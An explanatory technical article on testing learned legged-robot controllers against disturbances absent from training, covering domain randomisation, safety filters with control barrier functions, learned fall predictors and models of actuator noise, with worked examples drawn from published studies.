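# Testing learned robot controllers against disturbances they were not trained for

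## What it means to test a robot against the unknown

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. It learns to do this through practice, mostly in simulation, rather than following rules an engineer wrote by hand. That practice covers a limited set of difficulties that engineers choose in advance, such as a certain amount of sensor noise, a certain range of floors and perhaps some pushes. Robots at work run into other difficulties too, so engineers also test controllers against disturbances they deliberately left out of training. A disturbance here is any force, noise or change to the robot's body that makes the robot move differently than it would from the command alone.

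In the simplest such test, a researcher kicks a four-legged robot in the side as it walks across a laboratory floor at a steady pace. Its controller was trained in simulation on uneven floors and with noisy sensors, but no simulated episode included a sudden sideways blow. The robot either catches itself with a quick step or falls over. The researcher repeats the kick, harder and softer, and counts the falls. How much anyone can conclude from that count depends on how the controller was developed and on what the researcher means by calling the kick unknown.

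### Training a controller in simulation

Roboticists used to coordinate each movement with hand-written algorithms based on simplified equations of the robot's physics. Today they train neural networks as "whole-body controllers" over many simulated runs, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes. They use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score.

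In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), an influential early demonstration on a large robot, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained neural networks to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg. At every time step of the simulation, the network receives an observation consisting of the body's tilt and velocity, the angles and speeds of the twelve joints, a short history of those joints, the network's previous output and the operator's commanded walking speed. It returns a target angle for each joint. A fixed, spring-like rule converts the gap between target and actual angle into torque, and the simulator computes where the robot goes next. The simulator then scores the step, lowering the score if the robot misses the commanded speed, uses too much torque or lets its feet slip. If the trunk hits the ground, the attempt ends with a penalty.

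After many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total score:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the controller, also called a policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. For walking, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) set γ to 0.9988, so that a reward 5.77 seconds ahead counted half as much as an immediate one. Training covered nine days of simulated time and took four hours on an ordinary desktop computer. The humanoid maker 1X claims in *Redwood Mobility* that a desktop graphics processor can now train a two-legged robot to stand and follow walking commands in simulation in under an hour.

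A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, and small mismatches can make a walking robot fall. When Hwangbo and colleagues trained with an idealised model of the motors, the real ANYmal could not take a single step without falling. They closed the gap partly by recording the real joints for a few minutes and training a second network to predict the torque the motors would actually deliver. They also varied masses, friction, noise and pushes at random within set ranges during simulated training, a method called domain randomisation.

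They mainly varied the robot's body and its sensors. They built 30 versions of the simulated ANYmal, and in each they shifted the centres of mass by up to 2 cm, changed the masses of the links by up to 15% and moved the joints by up to 2 cm. They also added random errors of up to 0.5 radians per second to the joint-speed readings, because the real robot computes those speeds from position signals and the results are noisy. A network trained on all these versions has to find a way of walking that works across the whole range of bodies. However, Fey, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Learning-based Framework to Adapt Legged Robots On-the-fly to Unexpected Disturbances* that a controller that copes with every body in the range is not necessarily the best one for the body the robot actually has.

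One equation is enough to show where a disturbance enters:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\,u(t),\,d(t)\big)$$

The state x holds the robot's posture and velocities, u is the controller's command, d is the disturbance, and f is the physics that takes the robot from one instant to the next. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, uses the same equation with w in place of d, and treats w as a random quantity with a given probability distribution. Noise in the actuators (the motors and their drives) alters the command before it reaches the joints. A payload changes the mass that the joints have to move. A kick adds a force on the trunk for a fraction of a second. In most designs the controller cannot measure d directly, and can respond only after the disturbance has changed x.

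In simulation, d comes from a distribution that engineers wrote down. The types, sizes, durations and timings in it make up the training range, and the learning algorithm maximises the average score over that range. The network still produces a command when a disturbance falls outside the range, but training has not directly constrained that command, and it may be a bad one. Hwangbo and colleagues encountered this problem when choosing the mathematical functions inside their network. They explain that functions without an upper limit could degrade performance on the real robot, because the commands could become very large in states that training had not visited. They chose a function with a built-in limit, which made the robot react less violently to disturbances. This limits the damage outside the training range but does not teach the controller what to do there.

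### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "unknown unknowns" entered everyday speech in February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, told a press briefing that besides the things we know we do not know, there are things we do not know we do not know. Engineers in the American aerospace industry already used a short form, "unk-unks", for problems that no project plan had allowed for.

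In his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas Dietterich (2017) defined known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly. Unknown unknowns are the aspects that the system's models do not capture. By this definition, the mass of ANYmal's legs was a known unknown, because the engineers knew they lacked the exact figure and gave it a range.

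Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, for two reasons. First, no one can list all the conditions an action depends on, or all its consequences. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs a tailpipe that isn't blocked by a potato. Second, even if a complete model were possible, it would be impractical. A learned model's error rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of every aspect of the world would need an enormous amount of data.

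For example, Dietterich's group trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 groups, and it did well on separate test images from those groups. Real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The system could only choose among those 54 groups, so it classified every twig as an insect. When the group added a rule for rejecting doubtful images, the rule wrongly rejected about a fifth of the familiar insects and let through about a fifth of the foreign objects. A robot controller likewise produces an answer to an unfamiliar input, but its answer is a set of motor torques. In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) still listed unknown failure modes among the basic features of the world outside the laboratory, and reported on methods for detecting anomalies and near misses.

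Road-vehicle engineers have since built the distinction into their procedures. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when no component has failed, classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous or harmless.

### Unknown to the controller, or unknown to the people

A disturbance can be unknown in two senses, which a tester has to keep apart. It may be unlike anything in the controller's simulated training episodes, or it may be something the people designing the test have not thought of. Anyone with access to the training code can check whether a disturbance is unknown in the first sense, but nobody can check for the second, because writing the disturbance down would make it known.

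Testers need to check whether a disturbance was really absent from a controller's training. Reporters tend to treat kicks as surprises. Digital Trends' *ANYmal dog robot can get back on its feet* presented the kicking of ANYmal as a trial of the "unexpected collision" that a robot would have to survive in the real world. But the training described by Hwangbo and colleagues included a disturbance, which grew along with other difficulties as training went on. Their robot withstood several pushes to the body during a walking test, which was impressive for its time but does not show that the controller could handle something its training had left out. Shoves have since become an ordinary part of training. According to Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet*, the robot company Figure had its simulated humanoids practise being tripped and shoved,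 so a push is not new to a controller trained this way.

Training can also expose a controller to the effects of a disturbance without simulating the disturbance itself. A kick changes the velocity of the trunk almost at once, so a controller whose simulated episodes begin with the robot already tipping or turning has practised much of what follows a kick. Hwangbo and colleagues started some of their episodes with random rotation of the body and random joint speeds. Searching a training file for "push" and finding nothing is therefore not enough to show that kicks are new to the controller.

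A more basic objection is that whoever injects a disturbance knows what it is, so no injected disturbance can be an unknown unknown. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers used a fan to disturb a drone that was improving its own controller in flight. A safety filter, a layer that overrides the controller when it predicts a violation, detected that the motion near the floor no longer fitted its model, took over and kept the drone safe. The paper introduces the experiment as one about conditions "unforeseen by the system designer", but the researchers had set up the fan themselves.

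The objection is right that the people running the test know about the fan. But the fan stands in for the draughts, doors and passing lorries that the drone will come across later and that, like the fan, are missing from its model. Examinations work in the same way. The examiner knows every question but can still learn something about the student from the result, provided that the student has not seen the paper.

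A test disturbance counts as unknown only if it meets three conditions. The controller must not have trained on it or on a close equivalent. The designers must not have had it in mind when they chose the sensors, the reward or the randomisation ranges. Nobody may have used results on the test to tune the controller or to choose between trained networks.

The condition on tuning is the easiest to break, because tuning looks like ordinary good engineering. In the ANYmal project, a separate controller for getting up after a fall worked on its first attempt on the real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues then raised its success rate to 100% by relaxing a limit on joint speed, and the robot righted itself from all nine of the random positions in which they placed it. But they had adjusted the controller after seeing it perform the task, so the perfect score cannot serve as evidence of how the controller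 handles surprises. A disturbance that meets all three conditions is a held-out disturbance, a type deliberately kept out of training so that it can serve as a test. It may not stay held-out, because once a particular kick becomes a standard trial, developers have every reason to add it to their simulations.

### Four degrees of novelty

A test disturbance can differ from those in training in several ways. It can be larger, come at a different time, combine familiar disturbances in a new way, or be of a new type. A report that a controller survived an untrained disturbance is hard to interpret without knowing which of these applies. A new disturbance is also not necessarily a harder one, since a gentle disturbance of a new type may be easier to survive than a familiar push at twice the force used in training.

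Some disturbances are of a kind that the controller met in training, but larger. Going slightly beyond the trained range is often harmless. ANYmal was trained on commanded forward speeds of up to 1 m/s, and Hwangbo and colleagues found that it reliably reached 1.2 m/s when commanded to go slightly faster. A speed command is not a disturbance, but following it required the same sort of extrapolation. Going further beyond the range can make failures much more common. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) reports simulations of a wheel that had to complete missions without entering a zone around a person or leaving its arena. A design based on learned models completed 84.0% of missions safely and broke one of these limits in 7.2%. When the researchers multiplied parameters of the simulated system by factors of 1.4 to 2, beyond the range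 that the design allowed for, safe completion fell to between 54.3% and 67.0%, and violations rose to between 20.7% and 37.0%. Another of their designs, intended to be robust, did better under the same changes, with 78.7% to 88.7% safe completion, but it still broke a limit in 6.0% to 12.3% of runs.

A force the robot met in training can still be a new test if its timing changes. Suppose that training applied one push every ten seconds, and the tester applies two pushes half a second apart. The second push arrives while the robot is still recovering from the first, with its weight on the wrong leg and its trunk already moving, so in the equation above, d is familiar but x is not. The moment within a single stride also matters, because a leg in the air cannot push back against the ground. A tester can control for this with a measure like the one Fey and colleagues feed to their network, a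 number between 0 and 1 for each leg that is 0 halfway through the swing and 0.5 halfway through the stance. By triggering pushes at chosen values, the tester can cover the whole stride instead of pushing at random moments.

New combinations of conditions are harder to spot because each condition on its own lies within the training range. For example, a robot that has practised separately with heavy loads, on slippery floors and under pushes may be pushed on a slippery floor while carrying a heavy load. Domain randomisation covers such cases in principle, but often with very few examples. If training varies three quantities independently and the test sets all three in the top tenth of their ranges, only one randomly drawn robot in a thousand has that combination. If training uses 30 versions of the body, as the ANYmal project did, the chance that at least one of them has it is about 3%. The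 engineers could truthfully state that every value in the test was inside the training range, even though the controller had almost certainly never practised on that combination.

A test with a new type of disturbance varies something that training did not. The humanoid controller in *Mind Your Steps* (2026) learned to place its feet on chosen spots, and the last stage of its training used moving pillars as footholds, so it never had to set a foot on a slope. The researchers then sent it up ramps, with 100 runs for each setting. With 30 cm steps, it succeeded every time when the ramp rose by a total of 5 or 10 cm, 47% of the time at 25 cm, and never at 35 cm. With 35 cm steps, it succeeded 89% of the time at 25 cm but only 6% at 35 cm. The skill carried over to slopes, which were absent from training, but it failed more often on steeper ones, which a single trial on the gentlest ramp would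 not have shown.

Real robots also meet new conditions outside planned tests. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same ANYmal controllers for more than three months while the robot's hardware changed. Different equipment altered its weight by roughly 2 kg, and it received a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. The weight change was modest compared with the variation in training, but the motor data recorded for the simulator did not include the stiffer spring. They report that all the controllers kept performing robustly, though they give no count of trials or falls for the altered robot, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

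Fey and colleagues set up a more deliberate case with the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot from MIT. They trained one network, in environments without disturbances, to predict how the robot moves when nothing disturbs it. A second learned model describes how deviations from that motion develop, and a planner uses it to adjust the speed command until the robot settles again. The researchers then loaded a box of water onto the robot's back. Water is an awkward load because it sloshes, so the force on the robot depends on how the robot has just been moving. They report that their method stabilised the robot under this load. A conventional controller beneath the learned parts handled the walking, using a physical model of the robot to compute leg forces. The robot's ability to stay on its feet was therefore due partly to that controller and partly to what the networks had learned.

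## What safety training assumes about disturbances

Besides staying upright, a walking robot has to keep its joints within their range, its motors within their torque limits, and its body clear of people and furniture. Breaking any such stated limit is a constraint violation. Engineers can discourage violations during training, add a layer that overrides dangerous commands, or train a second network to predict violations and steer the robot away from them. All of these methods need some description of the disturbance d, and their protection can fail when the robot meets something the description left out.

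Brunke and colleagues rank safety requirements by strength. A hard constraint must hold at every moment, a probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability, and a soft constraint only penalizes violations or limits their expected total over a run. An engineer has to assume how often each disturbance occurs to calculate an expected total, and has to assume a largest possible disturbance to guarantee that a limit will always hold.

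### Limits on the average violation

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward, as Hwangbo and colleagues did whenever ANYmal's trunk hit the ground. The engineer has to guess how large the penalty should be. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the engineer state an acceptable amount of violation instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le b$$

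Here c_t is the cost at step t, for example 1 if the robot breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and b is the budget. Many algorithms penalize violations, increasing the penalty while the average cost exceeds b and reducing it when the average falls below b.

The constraint applies to an average over the training range, so rare disturbances have little effect on it. Suppose the constraint allows one fall per hundred episodes (ignoring the discount γ), and one simulated episode in a hundred contains a hard push. A controller that falls after every hard push and at no other time just meets the constraint. A tester who applies only hard pushes will see it fall every time, even though it was trained with hard pushes and satisfied its safety constraint.

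Domain randomisation also averages over different versions of the robot. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues show that this average can underestimate the danger on a real machine. They prove that the real robot's expected cost is at most the simulated average plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulator and reality. Nobody can compute that mismatch before deployment, so their method estimates it. At each training step, it gives the same state and command to several simulators with different randomised physics. It then adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the next states they predict, so the controller learns to avoid movements for which these predictions differ.

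The SPiDR paper tested controllers trained entirely in simulation on a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, with five runs per controller on the car and ten on the Go1. Controllers trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. Those trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. On the Go1, RAMU, an earlier method designed for robustness, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials without falling.

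The main disturbance in these trials was whatever the simulators had got wrong about the real machines. This makes the trials a fair test of unanticipated disturbances, although we can't tell from them which error mattered. The penalty for disagreement between simulators also covers only the physics that the simulators vary. If none of them includes a sideways kick, they all predict the same undisturbed motion, and the controller gets no extra penalty for standing in a posture from which a kick would topple it.

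Averaging over time can also hide severe violations, because a run with many tiny violations can have the same total violation as a run with one disastrous one. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the peak cost, the worst violation in a run. They show that the usual method of adjusting a penalty on violations may fail to find the best controller under such a limit, and they use a different training objective. Their limit must hold for every version of the physics within a chosen distance of the simulator. This requirement replaces the average over the training range with a bound on how wrong the simulator can be.

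The tests used two simulated machines and varied gravity at random. The first was a cart that balances a pole and has to stay near the centre of its track. Gravity varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test. The method's controller had a peak cost of zero, but a version trained with the same objective and no gravity noise also stayed within the limit, so training with varied gravity was not essential for meeting it. The second machine was a running robot with a limit on joint torque. Its controller stayed within the limit and earned the highest reward, but the test varied gravity less than training had, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2.0.

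### Filters and the largest disturbance

A safety filter can check each command just before the robot carries it out, without changing the trained controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter picks the command closest to the controller's own among those that keep h from falling too fast. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the limit.

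Take a small wheeled robot near the edge of a platform. Let x be its distance from the edge in metres, u its commanded velocity, with positive values pointing away from the edge, and d any extra velocity that comes from wind or a slipping floor. Then x' = u + d, where x' is the rate of change of x, and the safety limit is h = x ≥ 0. If the engineer assumes that d never exceeds D in either direction, the filter can require

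$$u \ge -\alpha h + D$$

where α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. The term D makes the robot lean away from the edge hard enough to cancel the worst disturbance the engineer expects. Substituting the command into the equation of motion gives

$$h' = u + d \;\ge\; -\alpha h + D + d \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

so h can shrink towards zero but never pass it, as long as |d| ≤ D.

Now let a disturbance of size D′, larger than D, push steadily towards the edge while the controller keeps trying to go that way too. The margin D no longer cancels it, and the distance follows

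$$h(t) = -\frac{D'-D}{\alpha} + \left(h(0)+\frac{D'-D}{\alpha}\right)e^{-\alpha t}$$

As the exponential term decays, h approaches −(D′ − D)/α. With α = 5 per second, D = 0.2 m/s and D′ = 0.5 m/s, this value is −0.3/5 = −0.06 m, or 6 cm past the limit. A robot that starts 20 cm from the limit crosses it after about 0.29 seconds.

A larger D would prevent this, but it would also keep the robot farther from the edge, even when nothing disturbs it. The minimum distance is D/α, which is 4 cm for D = 0.2 m/s and 10 cm for D = 0.5 m/s, so a robot that has to work near the edge cannot use a very large D. Raising α to 20 per second cuts the overshoot from 6 cm to 1.5 cm, but it also lets the robot approach from 20 cm away at up to 3.8 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s.

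### How far past the limit

The example belongs to a general theory called input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define it by enlarging the safe set. A system has the property if, for every disturbance up to some maximum size, the state stays within

$$\{x : h(x) + \gamma(\|d\|_\infty) \ge 0\}$$

where ‖d‖∞ is the largest value the disturbance reaches and γ is a function that is zero when there is no disturbance and rises with its size. For the wheeled robot with no margin D in its filter, γ is simply the size of the disturbance divided by α, so a disturbance of 0.5 m/s can take it 10 cm over the edge. The margin of 0.2 m/s reduces this to the 6 cm found above.

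The "input" in input-to-state safety is the disturbance, but it is easily confused with the control command, so *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) recommends the clearer term "disturbance-to-state safety". A system can satisfy the definition and still cross its original safety limit. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a barrier function meeting the definition generally keeps the system only within an enlarged safe set, and it proposes conditions that keep the system within the original set when the errors in the command are small.

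Without this property, a small disturbance can push a system arbitrarily far past its safe limit. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. With no disturbance, the command u = 0 is safe because x shrinks by itself. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x is at 2, x grows without bound. If the controller applies u = −x² instead, the same disturbance can take x no further than 2.25. Tests that don't disturb the command won't reveal this difference, because both controllers pass them.

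A tester can check a formula for γ by measuring overshoot. For the wheeled robot with its margin of 0.2 m/s, steady disturbances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m/s should produce overshoots of up to 2, 4 and 6 cm. If the robot overshoots by more, the model is missing something besides the size of d.

Newer filters for more complicated robots make the same kind of assumption. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes bounded disturbances to the commands. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes a bounded set of disturbances and a bounded set of commands that the motors can carry out. The engineer still has to choose those sets. Some designs use a disturbance observer to estimate d while the robot moves, but the estimate lags after a sudden change.

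### Motor limits and sudden impacts

The calculation above assumed that the robot could carry out whatever the filter commanded. To hold its position 6 cm past the edge against a disturbance of 0.5 m/s, the wheeled robot has to drive back at 0.5 m/s. If its motors can manage only 0.4 m/s, they reach their limit when the robot is 4 cm past the edge. Instead of settling at 6 cm, the robot then keeps sliding outward at 0.1 m/s, and ten seconds later it is about a metre further out.

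One way to keep a robot safe is to check that a fallback controller could still return it to a safe state without exceeding its motor limits. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends this method to disturbed systems. Its proof assumes that the disturbance never exceeds a known constant and that the fallback controller works for every disturbance up to that constant. An unmodelled disturbance can violate either assumption.

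Sensor noise can also drive the motors to their limits, even when it stays within its assumed bound. The wheeled robot follows velocity commands directly, but a motor torque changes a joint's speed before its position. With torque commands, a filter for a position limit has to use higher derivatives of h, which magnify rapid fluctuations. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) analyses common filters for systems in which the command first appears in the third derivative of h or later. For the third derivative, the magnification grows with the cube of the frequency, so doubling the frequency of the noise multiplies its effect on the command by eight.

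An impact causes a different problem. Suppose the wheeled robot is 4 cm from the edge when something shoves it outward at 3 m/s for a twentieth of a second. Even with motors strong enough to carry out the filter's commands, it would end up about 9 cm past the edge. The settling formula gives 56 cm past the edge because it describes a shove that never stops. Setting D to 3 m/s would cover the shove, but the filter would then keep the robot 60 cm from the edge at all times.

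A kick to a walking robot is worse still, because it changes the trunk's velocity almost instantly. The barrier condition limits how fast h changes, but an instantaneous jump has no finite rate. *Safety Control of Impulsive Systems with Control Barrier Functions and Adaptive Gains* (2025) therefore also requires h to still be at least zero just after each jump. The engineer can verify this only for jumps that the model includes. Because no command can act during a jump, the engineer must also keep the robot far enough from the limit beforehand.

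*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a filter that can impose new safety limits on a trained humanoid controller without retraining. The researchers designed it to interfere as little as possible with the controller's own recovery movements, but they state that it does not yet account for disturbances that make the robot fall. Some versions of the filter can also take the robot into situations the controller did not encounter in training.

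### Learning to predict a fall

For a platform edge, h is a distance, but nobody can write an equally simple formula for all the postures from which a four-legged robot will fall. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a network to identify those postures. All their tests take place in simulation, on a four-legged Unitree Go2.

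The network, called a safety critic, uses the robot's state and proposed command to estimate the probability that the robot will get through the next H time steps without a fall or other event that ends the episode. It trains on simulated runs. A state gets the label 1 if nothing ended the episode in the following H steps and 0 otherwise, and later failures count for less than imminent ones. Failures become rare as the controller improves, so the researchers store them separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. Other terms in the training objective make the critic's estimates change smoothly and penalise estimates that drop too fast along safe runs.

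The method uses five critic networks, each trained from a different random starting point. When the critics disagree, it relies on the more pessimistic ones, averaging over the worst 40% of the distribution. This guards against a single network being overconfident about an unfamiliar state. It helps only if at least some of the five rate the state as dangerous, and they may all fail to do so because they learn from the same simulated runs.

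The filter then applies a version of the barrier condition to the predicted probability. With the published settings, a value of 0.9 may fall no lower than 0.7 in one step. If the proposed command u₀ would break the condition, the filter changes it to

$$u^\star = u_0 + \frac{[\,c-a^\top u_0\,]_+}{\|a\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\;a$$

The vector a points in the direction of the command change that raises predicted safety fastest, and c is the condition's threshold. When the command already meets the condition, the bracket is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. σ is the spread of the critics' predictions, and λ is a constant set to 1,000. The filter makes smaller corrections when the critics disagree more, but the large λ keeps this effect small unless a is small. The filter also runs during training, where an extra term rewards the controller for proposing commands that need little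 correction.

This filter assumes that d will behave as it did in training, because its labels record how often the robot fell under the training disturbances. It has no bound D. If pushes come twice as often in the test as in training, a posture that the critic rates as 90% safe may be much less safe.

Ju and colleagues compared their method with two others. One was plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) with domain randomisation. The other was the same PPO controller with a neural barrier filter, which uses a network to learn h but looks only one step ahead. They varied how often a disturbance struck and plotted the success rates as curves, without stating the percentages.

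When noise was added to the commands, plain PPO's success rate fell sharply, even when the noise was infrequent. At moderate to high frequencies, PPO failed almost every time, while the new method still completed a large fraction of episodes. The neural barrier filter did better than PPO but worse than the new method. Under sudden pushes, the success rates of all three declined more gradually, and their ranking was the same. The new method's advantage was larger on uneven ground.

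How much this shows about unanticipated disturbances depends on what the controllers had practised:

| Test condition | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes, simulated as sudden jumps in the motion of the trunk and joints | Yes | Twice as large, at varying frequency |
| Random noise on the commands | Not among the listed randomisations | Standard deviation of half the command range, at varying frequency |
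| Uneven ground | No | Randomly generated |

The tests therefore used stronger and more frequent versions of pushes that all three controllers had already practised recovering from. The results show that the critic helps under these conditions, but not how well the method would work if training had included no pushes.

The noise is closer to a held-out disturbance, but PPO explores by adding randomness to its own commands, so every controller had some experience of noisy commands in training. Ju and colleagues describe the noise as imitating poor output from the controller, which suggests that it enters before the filter, where the filter can still correct it. Noise in a real motor arises after the filter's last correction, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

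Even the noise no longer counts as held-out, because the researchers used test results to choose their design. They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps under the same kinds of noise and pushes, and recommended 25 steps, or half a second, because it did best overall. (Their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value the main comparison used.) They also chose their main type of critic partly by its results under these disturbances. An alternative critic, which predicts the next state with the simulator's standard physics, did worse under pushes but better under frequent noise.

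Under pushes, the critic missed 8.0% of failures on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, which was new to it. SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, missed 16.8% on flat ground and 24.8% on uneven ground. On flat ground, the new critic gave an average of 30 steps' warning (about 0.6 seconds), compared with 12 steps (about 0.24 seconds) for SafeFall. The new critic's reported accuracy of about 60% does not fit these figures, since a predictor with these miss rates and few false alarms should be right more than 80% of the time. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but both predictors missed more failures on the unfamiliar ground.

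### Counting violations when the physics changes

Success rates of this kind record only whether the robot finished, so they can miss a controller that stays upright while overloading its motors. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) counts limit violations directly. A learned controller without a filter broke its limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and 10.04 times a second on the real robot, mostly by demanding too much torque. With a barrier filter, violations in simulation fell to zero. When the researchers ended runs only for a fall or a timeout, the unfiltered controller survived about as well as the filtered ones.

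*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) measured how often simulated robots broke safety limits when their physics changed. Two simple robots had to reach targets, press buttons, push objects and follow circles without hitting obstacles or leaving a permitted area. For training, the researchers drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from the range 0.3 to 1.7. For testing, they drew these values from the ranges 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles.

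The method estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements, predicts where each candidate command would lead, and rejects commands whose predicted outcome is too close to a violation. It sets the safety margin from its recent prediction errors, using a statistical procedure designed to keep the true error within the margin 98% of the time. The researchers compared it with six established methods for safe reinforcement learning, and even gave those methods the true values of the changed quantities.

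Two of the established methods, CPO and Saute, kept violations low in the test but did the task poorly. The others gave inconsistent results as the physics changed. The new method generally had few violations and did the task well. Its detailed safety check activated about 7% to 29% of the time, depending on the robot and task.

This is good evidence about familiar quantities pushed beyond their trained range. It is weaker evidence about sudden events, because each episode kept the same physics from start to finish, which gave the method time to estimate it. A margin built from recent errors is still small when the first kick arrives, and widens only after the prediction has failed. Kwon and colleagues warn that the method can give false confidence when its assumptions don't hold, and they recommend testing it against rare events and harsher changes.

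## Random noise in the actuators

A motor never delivers exactly the torque that its controller commands. Gears rub, battery voltage drops, and messages from the computer reach the motor late. Testers imitate these errors by altering the command in software, which takes little effort on a real robot as well as in simulation. The difficulty of the test depends on where they alter the command and how quickly the error changes.

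### From the network's output to the torque

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, describe the path from network to motor for Kyon, a four-legged robot weighing 68 kg. Fifty times a second, the network outputs a number a for each of the twelve joints, and the software converts it into a target angle:

$$q^{\text{ref}} = q^{\text{def}} + s\,a$$

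Here q^def is the joint's angle in a default posture, and s is 0.5 radians. A position loop, the same kind of spring-like rule that ANYmal used, then computes the torque from the joint's actual angle q and speed q̇:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{ref}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

The stiffness K_p is 300 and the damping K_d is 10. An error of 0.1 in the network's output moves the target by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, which immediately changes the torque by 300 × 0.05 = 15 newton-metres (N·m).

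A tester can add noise at several points along this path. In the formulas below, ε is a random error, t is the control step, and a tilde marks the altered quantity.

| What the tester alters | Formula | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output | $\tilde a_t = a_t + \varepsilon_t$ | Errors in the command |
| The torque | $\tilde\tau_t = \tau_t + \varepsilon_t$ | Friction, uneven motor output |
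| Motor strength | $\tilde\tau_t = k\,\tau_t$, with k from 0 to 1 | A weak or dead motor |
| Timing | $\tilde a_t = a_{t-n}$ | A delay of n steps |
| Delivery | $\tilde a_t = \tilde a_{t-1}$ with probability p, otherwise $a_t$ | Lost messages |
| The joint itself | $q_t = q_{t_0}$ from time $t_0$ on | A jammed gear |

Some of these errors depend on what the robot is doing. Suppose one of Kyon's knees has to supply 30 N·m to hold the robot up. At full strength, the motor does this when the knee sags 0.1 radians below its target. At 70% strength, the knee has to sag 0.14 radians to produce the same torque, so the position loop compensates for part of the fault. A delay has no effect while the target stands still, but if the target moves at 5 radians per second during a quick step, a delay of one 20 ms control step puts the target 0.1 radians behind, which causes a torque error of 30 N·m.

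Two tests with the same name can also impose nearly opposite faults. On Kyon, setting k to zero leaves the joint swinging freely. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) weaken the joints of robots with position loops by scaling the network's output a instead of the torque. Scaling a to zero keeps the target at the default angle, and the loop still holds the joint there at full strength. They describe this as a fully disabled action channel, but mechanically it is closer to a jammed joint than to a dead motor.

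### Perturbed and replaced commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two general models of a command that goes wrong. Both include an adversary, a second network trained to choose the command ā that harms the robot most. In the noisy model, the robot carries out a mixture of the two commands:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

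In the probabilistic model, the adversary sometimes takes over completely:

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ \bar a & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

If commands run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.1, mixing can change a command by at most 0.2. Replacement can move a command from one end of the range to the other, but it happens in only a tenth of the steps on average. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) builds on the replacement model and limits the probability that the adversary takes control.

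Tessler and colleagues liken mixing to a constant force or a change in the robot's mass, and replacement to a sudden push. The comparison with a push can mislead, because each command is replaced at random, independently of the ones before it. On a robot that receives 50 commands a second, a disturbance lasting a tenth of a second requires five replacements in a row. With α at 0.1, that happens about once every 37 minutes. Deliberately replacing several consecutive commands would give testers something more like a push.

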